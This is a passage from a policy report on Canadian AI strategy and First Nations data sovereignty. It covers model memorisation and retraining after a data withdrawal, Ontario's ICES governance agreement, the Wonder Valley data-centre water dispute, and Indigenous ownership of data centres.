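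Given one patient with each label, the second model matched them correctly about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first model was also no more likely to reveal a depression diagnosis for patients in its training data than for other patients. However, when the team deliberately overtrained a model on just 1,000 patients, it memorized the labels almost perfectly. A carelessly trained model built from one small community's records could therefore be much riskier than a national one.

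Most of this research is about language models, which can reproduce text they were trained on. The Moncton firm's model outputs only a probability, so it can't reproduce Anne's record, and the risk to her privacy is probably small. Elsipogtog might still object if the community had refused to let a company build a product from its X-rays, even though the product can't reproduce them.

### Training again

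The dependable remedy is to delete the records and retrain the model from the beginning. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that information can be hard to remove any other way. A small company might need a few weeks of work and another compute bill to retrain a wrist model, while retraining a large language model could cost many millions of dollars. In both cases, the developer has to test the new version before patients rely on it.

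To retrain, the firm must also still have the other 199,300 X-rays. Privacy rules often require researchers to destroy data when a project ends, which is sensible, but a firm that has destroyed its data can't retrain without requesting all of it again. Somebody has to decide in advance who keeps the training set, where, and for how long.

The firm could prepare for a withdrawal more cheaply by dividing its X-rays into 20 groups of 10,000, training a separate small model on each group, and averaging the 20 answers. If all 700 of Elsipogtog's X-rays were in one group, the firm would have to retrain only one of the 20 models after a withdrawal, or 5% of the work. If they were scattered at random, each group would have about 35 of them, and the firm would have to retrain all 20 models. The method might make the product slightly less accurate, since each small model is trained on fewer images.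 It also works only if the firm knows which X-rays are Elsipogtog's before it starts, which depends on whether the hospital asked the question discussed earlier.

### Ontario's experience

Since 2012, Ontario has been trying a requirement that First Nations agree before anyone uses their data, and research has not stopped.

As with CIHI, Ontario hospitals can send patient records to ICES, a non-profit research institute, without asking patients. As a condition, the privacy commissioner must approve the institute's safeguards every three years, according to its profile, *ICES*. This review protects individuals but gives First Nations no say. In 1991 a provincial cancer agency used a copy of the Indian Register to study cancer among First Nations without their knowledge. Chiefs of Ontario's *Research & Data Management* describes the lack of consent but acknowledges that the study showed the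 value of such research.

In April 2012 the Chiefs of Ontario, a coordinating body for 133 First Nations, signed a data governance agreement with ICES. The agreement covers the Indian Register and any data that identifies First Nations by postal code or location, so it would apply to the file with Anne's name removed. Researchers then linked the register to provincial health records for 201,678 people, according to *Indigenous health data and the path to healing*.

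Researchers who want to use the linked data for an Ontario-wide study must apply to a First Nations committee, which has to approve the project before they can see any of the data. According to *Indigenous and Tribal Peoples Data Governance in Health Research*, they also discuss the plan with community representatives, who help interpret the results and decide how to share them. The application fee is $1,500, though the committee will consider exceptions.

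The committee meets twice a year, in May and November. Anyone who misses the 15 April deadline for the May meeting waits about seven months for the next one. There seems to be no public figure for the average wait from first contact to getting the data. In May 2026 the committee wasn't taking new applications, which is a weakness if its approval is the only way to get the data.

The agreement has produced many studies, including reports on diabetes over two decades, on mental health and addictions care, and on ageing, the last using health records from nearly 55,000 people. The Chiefs of Ontario also led a study of opioid prescriptions between 2013 and 2021 (*Trends in the dispensing of opioids for pain and concurrent benzodiazepine use*). *Indigenous Peoples' Data During COVID-19* notes that First Nations could use the existing agreement when COVID-19 arrived. Negotiating one during the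 pandemic would have been much harder.

Smaller groups have made their own arrangements. The North Shore Tribal Council let ICES link anonymous records from an addiction treatment centre but kept ownership of the data and control over the analysis, according to *Community trial evaluating the integration of Indigenous healing practices*. ICES also partners with the Métis Nation of Ontario and several Inuit organisations, according to a presentation published by HDRN Canada (2025).

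This is good evidence that early rules and large-scale health research can coexist. It is weaker evidence about commercial AI, because First Nations wanted these studies of their own health. A committee that readily approves a diabetes report may be slower with a company that wants to sell a model, and should probably be more careful.

Researchers also do not adopt such rules by default. *Indigenous data governance approaches applied in research using routinely collected health data* reviewed 85 studies and found that 93% described ethics approval, but only 41% described any aspect of data sovereignty.

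### The institute behind the Data Space

CIHI, the government's partner for the Health Sector Data Space, already requires approval from the appropriate First Nations, Inuit or Métis authorities before it releases data that can identify Indigenous people or communities, according to a 2023 copy of its *First Nations, Inuit and Métis*. The Data Space could adopt this rule, so the government would not have to write a new one.

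CIHI has done this on a modest scale. In 2018 the Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority began using CIHI's system to get hospital data for the 31 First Nations it serves, and by September had published its first regional report on children's health. In Alberta, some First Nations use CIHI's home-care assessments and decide whether to share the results. CIHI says waits for assisted living and long-term care fell significantly in those communities, though it gives no figures and other changes may have helped.

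However, the policy applies only when CIHI releases or discloses data. If a company trained a model inside CIHI's secure system and took away only the model, Anne's X-ray would stay in that system, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether this counted as a release. The Data Space therefore needs a rule that mentions training.

### Building the tool as well as the rules

In New Zealand, a Māori community was in charge of a language technology project from the first recording. The Māori organisation Te Hiku Media worked with Nvidia on software that transcribes spoken Māori with more than 90% accuracy. Margaret Yun-Pu Tu, an Indigenous legal scholar from Taiwan, argues in Policy Options that the project succeeded because Māori people led it and built it around their community's values. Māori control clearly didn't prevent a good result, but it may not be the whole explanation, since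 Te Hiku also had a very capable technical partner.

The National Research Council of Canada's Indigenous languages project works with communities on tools they can maintain themselves. Otherwise, a community could own its recordings but still depend on an outside company to keep the software running, and a contract can't fix that problem.

Hospital data is harder for a community to control than language recordings. A language community can decide whether to make a recording and can keep the only copy. Anne needed her X-ray, and the hospital had it before anyone in Elsipogtog knew she had fallen.

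### The case for starting now

The best argument against waiting is that patients get hurt while people negotiate. If a tool like CHARTWatch really prevents five deaths per 1,000 patients, a seven-month delay on a ward that treats 2,000 patients a year would lead to about six more deaths, including some among First Nations patients. NCCIH, a Canadian centre for Indigenous public health, warns that poor data about Indigenous peoples can lead to bad policy and unfair funding. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Will your Indigenous government be able to identify its citizens* explains that First Nations also want to find their own citizens in health databases so they can plan services and argue for funding.

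Those deaths count against early governance only if the negotiation delays the tool. If New Brunswick and Elsipogtog negotiated during the first two of VITAL's five years of construction, patients would lose nothing. The delay harms patients when officials put off the negotiation until the software is ready, because everyone then has to wait for the talks to finish.

Some communities would struggle to take part even with plenty of notice, because they lack staff and equipment. Good consultation can also be slow. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer spent three years with First Nations, Inuit and Métis partners on ideas for measuring cancer care, according to *Advancing First Nations, Inuit and Métis cancer data sovereignty*. At that pace, a developer who waited for every community to settle every detail would fall several generations of AI behind.

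Rules written before anyone has seen the system can also be bad, because they tend to ban harmless things and leave out dangerous ones. Ontario signed its agreement ten years before ChatGPT came out, and CIHI's policy doesn't clearly cover AI training. It is reasonable to leave some rules until there is a system to examine.

Many rules can be added later. A platform can close accounts, shorten licences, raise fees and order new audits years after it opens, provided its first contracts reserve the right to do so. Without such a clause, a company with a ten-year licence can refuse. Audits also benefit from planning. Stibbe and colleagues could run their most telling test only because they had put the random labels into the records before training.

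### Which decisions can wait

| Decision | Can it wait? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether hospitals record a patient's community | No | Staff can't reliably fill it in years later |
| Who keeps the key that matches codes to patients | No | Without it, nobody can find a record to withdraw |
| Whether a company may train on the records | No | Only retraining dependably removes them |
| How the company would retrain after a withdrawal | Not past the start of training | It has to group the records and arrange to keep them |
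| Whether anyone may download the data or the model | No | Nobody can recall every copy |
| Whether results may name a community | Until publication | Corrections don't undo a bad reputation |
| Who may log in, and for how long | Yes | Managers can close accounts |
| Fees, reporting and the number of audits | Yes | The platform can change them if its contracts allow |

The decisions that can't wait would fit into a short agreement, and Elsipogtog wouldn't have to make all of them before VITAL started. The firm could leave out the community's X-rays until Elsipogtog decided, and add them later with a little more training. Taking them out after training would mean training the system again.

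If the firm leaves Elsipogtog's X-rays out of training, the model might work less well for patients from the community. The community could find out by letting the firm test the model on the X-rays without training on them. Testing doesn't change the numbers inside the model, so Elsipogtog could still withdraw its X-rays if it disliked the result.

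## Who decides and who benefits

A community can keep its X-rays out of an AI model while it decides whether to share them, but it has less control over land and water, because a province can license them to someone else in the meantime. One Alberta First Nation makes this complaint and has gone to court over one of the largest data centres ever proposed in Canada. Other First Nations want to build data centres themselves.

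### The Wonder Valley dispute

O'Leary Digital, the company of investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary, plans to build Wonder Valley, a data-centre campus about 40 kilometres south of Grande Prairie in northwestern Alberta. *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) puts the cost at $70 billion and the size at 7.5 GW. The 7.5 GW is more than the 5.5 GW that ISED expects all of Canada's commercial users to need in 2030.

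The finished Wonder Valley campus would need 24 million cubic metres of water a year, according to *O'Leary data centre faces setback in court* (Appel, 2026). Alberta has licensed a quarter of that, up to six million cubic metres a year from the Smoky River. The local government, the Municipal District of Greenview, holds the licence and intends the water for the campus.

Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation has about 4,000 members and is, by its own account, the closest First Nation to the site. It belongs to Treaty 8, an 1899 agreement that covers most of northern Alberta and protects hunting, fishing and trapping. In a press release the month after O'Leary announced the project, Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation (2025) complained that nobody had consulted it. Chief Sheldon Sunshine fears that the project will worsen the region's drought and heat the surrounding land. Nearly all the electricity that chips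 use turns into heat, but it is harder to say how much warmer the area would get. An environmental impact assessment would be the normal way to find out.

Alberta decided not to require an environmental impact assessment for Kevin O'Leary's proposed AI data centre because water and power systems already exist at the site, according to CBC News' *AI data centre proposed by Kevin O'Leary* (2026). The developer still needs other assessments before it can get permits.

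The fullest account of the court case is Walker (2026), in *O'Leary Digital appeal adds new front*. Together with the later filings, it gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Alberta decides it need not consult Sturgeon Lake about the water licence, and does not tell the Nation |
| December 2024 | O'Leary announces Wonder Valley |
| 10 February 2025 | Greenview applies for the licence |
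| 14 February 2025 | Alberta's Indigenous relations minister tells the Nation that nobody has applied |
| March 2025 | Greenview agrees to sell land to O'Leary Digital, subject to conditions |
| January 2026 | The Nation obtains the November 2024 decision through a disclosure order |
| April 2026 | Alberta's Environmental Appeals Board dismisses the Nation's appeal against the licence |
| 13 August 2026 | A judge lets the Nation's court challenge to the licence go ahead |
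| September and October 2026 | The Nation files two more challenges |
| December 2026 | The court is due to hear the water case |

The appeals board dismissed the case because it found that the licence did not directly or adversely affect the Nation. O'Leary Digital then tried to have the court challenge thrown out, arguing that the Nation should have notified the company. Justice P.K. Johal refused. The company had based its claim on a 59-page agreement with Greenview, but had blacked out so much of it that only five pages were readable. O'Leary Digital has appealed the decision.

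The September filing challenges the exemption from an environmental assessment as "irrational". The October filing challenges Alberta's decisions to use the lowest level of consultation and to give the Nation 15 working days to respond to the project plans. As of early December, there is no public report of a hearing or ruling in the water case, so no court is known to have decided whether Alberta did anything wrong.

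It is also uncertain whether Wonder Valley will be built. The newsletter article *Alberta's Data-Centre Rush* (factsmtr, 2026) reports that O'Leary Digital had not applied for approval to generate power by June, and that the planned start had slipped from 2026 to 2029. The company says it is fully committed to the project.

### What the duty to consult requires

The Crown, meaning the federal and provincial governments, has a duty to consult Indigenous peoples on decisions that could harm their Aboriginal or treaty rights. Taking water from the Smoky River could plausibly trigger this duty, because less water in a dry year could mean fewer fish. The Supreme Court applied the duty to Treaty 8 in 2005, holding that Ottawa should have done more to consult the Mikisew Cree First Nation before approving a winter road.

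The Crown owes more consultation when the right is stronger and the harm more serious. A letter and a chance to reply may be enough for a small effect, but for a large one officials may have to meet the community, share technical studies, change the project and explain in writing how they dealt with objections. Fifteen working days looks very short for a 7.5 GW campus, particularly if the Nation has to hire a hydrologist first.

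The effects of small permits add up, though Alberta could reply that each one covers only a small part of the project. In 2021, a British Columbia court found that the province had infringed another First Nation's Treaty 8 rights through the combined effect of many industrial projects. Two more Treaty 8 nations are challenging Alberta's whole consultation system, partly because it limits talks to "site-specific" issues, according to JFK Law's *Alberta Court of Appeal confirms that systemic challenge to provincial consultation regime*.

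Companies don't owe First Nations a duty to consult, and British Columbia's Court of Appeal held in 2012 that municipalities don't either. Greenview's role is contentious because a province usually has to consult before it sells Crown land, but here the land passes through a municipality on its way to the developer. Canada's National Observer's *'Absolute failure': First Nation slams Alberta and Kevin O'Leary's data centre moves* (2026) reports Sturgeon Lake's complaint that Alberta is evading its obligations this way. Alberta's argument that the municipality has no duty to consult is weaker for the water licence, because the province issued it directly.

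First Nations have had mixed results in similar cases. In 2015, a British Columbia appeal board revoked an energy company's water licence, partly because the Crown had failed to consult the Fort Nelson First Nation (Bankes, in *Provincial Environmental Appeal Boards*). In 2010, Alberta's Court of Appeal agreed that the province had a duty to consult two First Nations on a water plan but rejected their challenge to the plan (Bankes, 2010, in *Water management planning and the Crown's duty to consult and accommodate*).

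Winning in court wouldn't give Sturgeon Lake a veto. The court would normally send the decision back, and Alberta could then consult properly and issue the same licence again. The delay would still give the Nation bargaining power because investors dislike waiting, so developers have their own reasons to start talks early. Khanna (2026), in *Energy firm apologizes to Bigstone Cree Nation*, reports that the company behind another planned gas plant and data centre, near Wabasca, Alberta, apologized this month.

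Alberta's regulators sometimes refuse a project. In August, the Alberta Utilities Commission turned down a 1.4 GW gas plant for a data centre in the town of Olds because the site was unsuitable (Hemmadi (2026), in *Alberta regulator rejects Olds power plant for data centre*).

### Whether Wonder Valley is "sovereign"

Nothing public shows that Wonder Valley receives federal money. Decoder.ca's *Wonder Valley Targets 7.5GW* (2026) reported in February that the company had hired investment banks to arrange private financing and had not named any major tenants. ISED hasn't published a list of applicants to its data-centre call, so O'Leary Digital may have applied. But TELUS is the only company Ottawa has publicly chosen.

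Whether the Wonder Valley campus would count as sovereign depends on who owns and uses it. If American hyperscalers rented all of it, it would fail the strategy's infrastructure test. The project is therefore weak evidence of how Ottawa treats First Nations in its own sovereign projects.

It is better evidence of what the federal tests leave out. If a Canadian pension fund bought the campus and rented it to Canadian cloud companies with no American business, the project could pass the federal tests for location, ownership and jurisdiction without anyone revisiting the water licence. ISED prefers data centres with Indigenous participation, but it could still choose a project without it for a lower price or an earlier opening date.

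Ottawa also has some say over projects it doesn't fund. Sturgeon Lake asked for a federal impact assessment, according to MacPherson in *O'Leary's Data Centre Will Be One of Earth's Largest Heat Sources*. In a March letter to Carney, Sunshine (2026) warned that Canada relies on Alberta's "defunct regulatory processes at its peril". Sunshine added that a threat from the United States can't justify fast approvals for projects owned by Americans or other foreigners. This is a fair objection to defending Wonder Valley on sovereignty grounds, although a province may want the jobs and tax revenue whoever owns the project.

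Federal policy seems to be moving the other way. According to headlines collected by First Peoples Law (2026), Bill C-39, which APTN News summarises as "one project, one review, one year", was advancing quickly through Parliament in late November. If a project gets only one review, the choice of government to conduct it matters much more.

### The comparison with Bill C-37

Keyvan Maleki's essay for the Canadian Science Policy Centre connects Wonder Valley to another federal bill, C-37, the proposed First Nations Clean Water Act. The bill would affirm First Nations' inherent jurisdiction over water on their lands, with enforceable standards and $4.6 billion in investment. But provinces would still issue the licences that determine how much water other people can take. Maleki argues that the bill would therefore recognize First Nations' jurisdiction without giving them control, and the AI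 strategy risks doing the same with data.

The comparison works well for Sturgeon Lake. The Nation couldn't stop Alberta from licensing water from the Smoky River, even with full authority over the taps on its reserve. Likewise, Elsipogtog could fully control the records in its own health centre but have no authority over the X-rays in a Moncton hospital.

Maleki admits that the analogy has limits. One is that water is scarce in a way that data isn't. If O'Leary Digital uses a cubic metre of water to cool its machines, nobody downstream can use it until it returns to the river, and some may evaporate, whereas copying an X-ray leaves the original in place. Another is that C-37 deals largely with drinking water, where the urgent problem is often a broken treatment plant rather than a rival user. Neskantaga First Nation, in northern Ontario, has been under a boil-water advisory for 31 years.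 Maleki accepts that a community in that position may care more about having working infrastructure than about controlling it.

The bill could still change. At the end of November, the AFN was calling for a stronger version.

### First Nations that want data centres

Woodland Cree First Nation, also in Treaty 8 territory, plans to buy a partly built power plant near Peace River and turn it into the Mihta Askiy data centre. The site would have 650 MW of gas power, with the first electricity due by mid-2027, according to the Western Standard. Alberta's technology minister says Indigenous ownership is 51%.

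A 51% stake may not give the First Nation control of the project. The project is a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business while limited partners put in money and share the profits. A limited partner that manages the business can become liable for its debts. The Government of Alberta says the company leading the plan is a wholly owned subsidiary of the developer, Sovereign Digital Infrastructure. The First Nation could therefore receive most of the profits while the developer chooses the tenants. The First Nation may have negotiated a veto over major decisions, but the partnership's terms don't appear to be public.

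Woodland Cree also benefited from the kind of fast approval that Sturgeon Lake opposes. Federal officials took 64 days to decide that Mihta Askiy needed no further assessment, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada provides early decision on Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* (2026). One Woodland Cree member welcomed the project "with open arms" in *The start of a whole new era*, a comment on the agency's website. First Nations don't share a single view of data centres or quick reviews.

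Other arrangements give First Nations anything from majority ownership to a chance at contracts:

| Project | What the First Nation gets | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mihta Askiy, Alberta (650 MW) | 51% Indigenous ownership; the developer's subsidiary leads | Seeking permits |
| Malahat Nation and DMG, British Columbia (30 MW) | Majority ownership of a utility supplying power and gas; joint development of the data centres | Memorandum of understanding |
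| Bell, Saskatchewan (first 300 MW) | George Gordon First Nation gets a role in procurement and workforce training | Bell plans to have it fully online by the end of 2027 |

The Malahat terms were reported by its partner, DMG Blockchain Solutions, which has an interest in presenting them favourably. George Gordon First Nation's agreement with Bell covers "Indigenous procurement participation and workforce development", according to paNOW's *George Gordon First Nation excited for Bell Canada partnership* (2026). That can bring income to local businesses, but much of it may stop when construction ends.

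The Bell agreement has not satisfied everyone in the community. *New AI Data Centre sparks concerns* (Raine, 2026) reports worries about the site's effects and a lack of consultation. A *Formal Request for Designation* also asked the federal environment minister to order a full assessment, citing the duty to consult George Gordon First Nation. The agency's *Vice-President's response* explains that under the Impact Assessment Act, a minister can't order one after construction has substantially begun. People who object to a data centre therefore need to hear about it early.

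Indigenous ownership is much more common in energy. Fasken's *Update on trends in Indigenous equity investments in Canada* (2026) counts almost 200 energy and related projects that Indigenous communities own wholly or in part. According to Fasken, British Columbia's latest call for power requires Indigenous equity, Ontario's Hydro One offers First Nations a half share in new transmission projects, and a $10 billion federal programme guarantees loans for such investments. First Nations also run networks, such as K-Net, a tribal council's service that has connected remote communities in northern Ontario to the internet and to doctors for decades.

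In a September statement, Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation (2025) called equity ownership "a loan-based buy-in" that makes First Nations junior partners. It wants a share of resource revenue, which it says would recognise First Nations as governments.

Suppose a First Nation borrows $100 million at 5% to buy part of a data centre. If its share of the profits is $8 million a year, it keeps $3 million after interest. If demand for AI falls and its share drops to $4 million, it loses $1 million a year and still owes the $100 million. A federal guarantee would lower the interest rate and protect the bank, but it wouldn't make the data centre profitable. Under revenue sharing, the First Nation would borrow nothing and receive, say, 2% of sales. It would usually earn less in a good year and have no shareholder vote, so a community that wants influence over the business might reasonably prefer to buy a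 stake.

Neither deal by itself gives a First Nation authority over data. Ownership would help more if the community reserved some of the machines for its own records, or made respect for OCAP a condition of every lease.

### Who can draw on the federal funds

A First Nation that wants federal support for compute would probably have to act through a company or join somebody else's bid:

| Measure | Whom it is for | A First Nation's likely route |
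|---|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund | Canadian companies with fewer than 500 employees and a product to sell | A company it owns |
| Large data-centre partnerships | Canadian firms and consortia | A company it owns, or a place in a consortium |
| Public supercomputer | Universities, colleges and non-profits lead bids; researchers and smaller firms use the machine | A partnership with a bidder, or research time |
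| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | The "most promising" Canadian AI firms | An AI company it owns |

None of these conditions excludes First Nations, and ISED may accept their governments in ways the strategy doesn't describe. The requirement for a commercial product could still be a problem. If Elsipogtog wanted to train a Mi'kmaw speech model and give it away to schools, it would have trouble showing the Compute Access Fund a commercial plan.

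A data centre owned by a First Nation could benefit from the same fund without applying to it. If the operating company met ISED's conditions for a sovereign provider, the fund could pay up to 80% of eligible customers' bills. Ottawa's promised guarantees could also help, because small new data centres have trouble finding creditworthy tenants.

ISED's strategy gives no budget for its commitment to Indigenous-led AI. This is common in the strategy, where only 14 of the 60 "key actions" include a dollar figure. Even the supercomputer has none in the text, although ISED had already announced its budget elsewhere. But another cultural measure in the same pillar, the Creative Technology Program, gets $50 million. Without a figure, Indigenous organisations can't plan around the commitment or show that the government has broken it.

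### Who makes the decisions

ISED chooses the large data-centre projects itself and uses AI to help summarise the proposals. "AI for All" doesn't name a body to allocate time on the public supercomputer, or reserve seats for First Nations on any body that allocates compute. Some of these bodies may have Indigenous members, but a member whom a minister picks for their expertise doesn't have a mandate from a First Nation.

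ISED promises Indigenous partners a role in only one new national body, the Workforce Alliances, which will identify skills gaps and coordinate training. That work is useful but unrelated to who gets the chips or the health records.

CIHI's release policy and the Indigenous-governed part of VITAL give First Nations more authority over data than over compute, at least on paper. Ottawa could extend CIHI's approach to compute by letting a First Nations committee review any project that would use First Nations data on the public supercomputer. The committee wouldn't need to review other projects, such as climate modelling or research on wrist X-rays from elsewhere, so most users would be unaffected.

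### Whether the public gets a share

Canadians who are not First Nations could also ask what they will get from sovereign AI. A few telecom and AI firms stand to benefit most directly from the spending. The government has offered Cohere up to $240 million, about a third of the AI Compute Challenge's funding. The first 89 companies in the Compute Access Fund got an average of $1.3 million each, which they will pay to the providers that rent them chips.

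Some of this money will then leave Canada. In *Hewers of code, drawers of data*, Naing (2026) compares AI to Canada's old trade in raw materials, which foreigners processed and sold back at a premium. American companies hold most of the important intellectual property, including the chip designs. Suppose the Moncton firm rents $600,000 of compute from a Canadian-owned provider, and half the provider's costs are for imported chips. The government pays $480,000 of the bill, but about $300,000 goes to foreign suppliers. Renting from a Canadian-owned provider still keeps more of the money in Canada than renting from Amazon would.

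ISED expects AI adoption to create up to 250,000 jobs by 2031, a little over 1% of current employment, but the strategy has no estimate of how many jobs AI will eliminate. The strategy separately promises up to 90,000 job opportunities, half of them through student placements and summer jobs. Those could help young people start careers, but many will last only a few months. ISED says it wants productivity gains to reach "paychecks, not just profits", but it has no wage target alongside its targets for jobs, adoption and GDP.

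Equity stakes are a more direct way to share profits. The $500 million Tech Growth Fund can buy shares in AI companies so that Canadians benefit if those companies succeed. If the fund paid $50 million for 5% of a company whose value then grew tenfold, the stake would be worth $500 million, or about $12 for each Canadian. That would be an excellent return but a small gain per person, and many start-ups fail. Ottawa also doesn't appear to get shares in a firm when it pays 80% of the firm's compute bill.

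Access for small firms is probably the government's best answer to the question of who benefits. Small and medium-sized companies can't build their own data centres, and cheaper compute lets some of them compete with Bell's and Cohere's bigger customers. The public gains if the Moncton firm's software finds fractures that a tired doctor would have missed, whoever owns the firm. But hospitals have to be able to afford the software, and the fund doesn't seem to require firms to charge public buyers a fair price.

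Concentrating support on a few large companies is defensible for data centres, because hardly anyone else can raise the billions they cost. It also gives Ottawa leverage to ask for something in return. The terms of the Budget 2026 guarantees are not yet settled, so the government could require any data centre that benefits from them to reserve a tenth of its capacity for hospitals, universities, non-profits and First Nations, and to provide it at cost. Across the planned 850 MW, that would be 85 MW, more than thirteen times what Buzz HPC has secured at Bell's site in Merritt.
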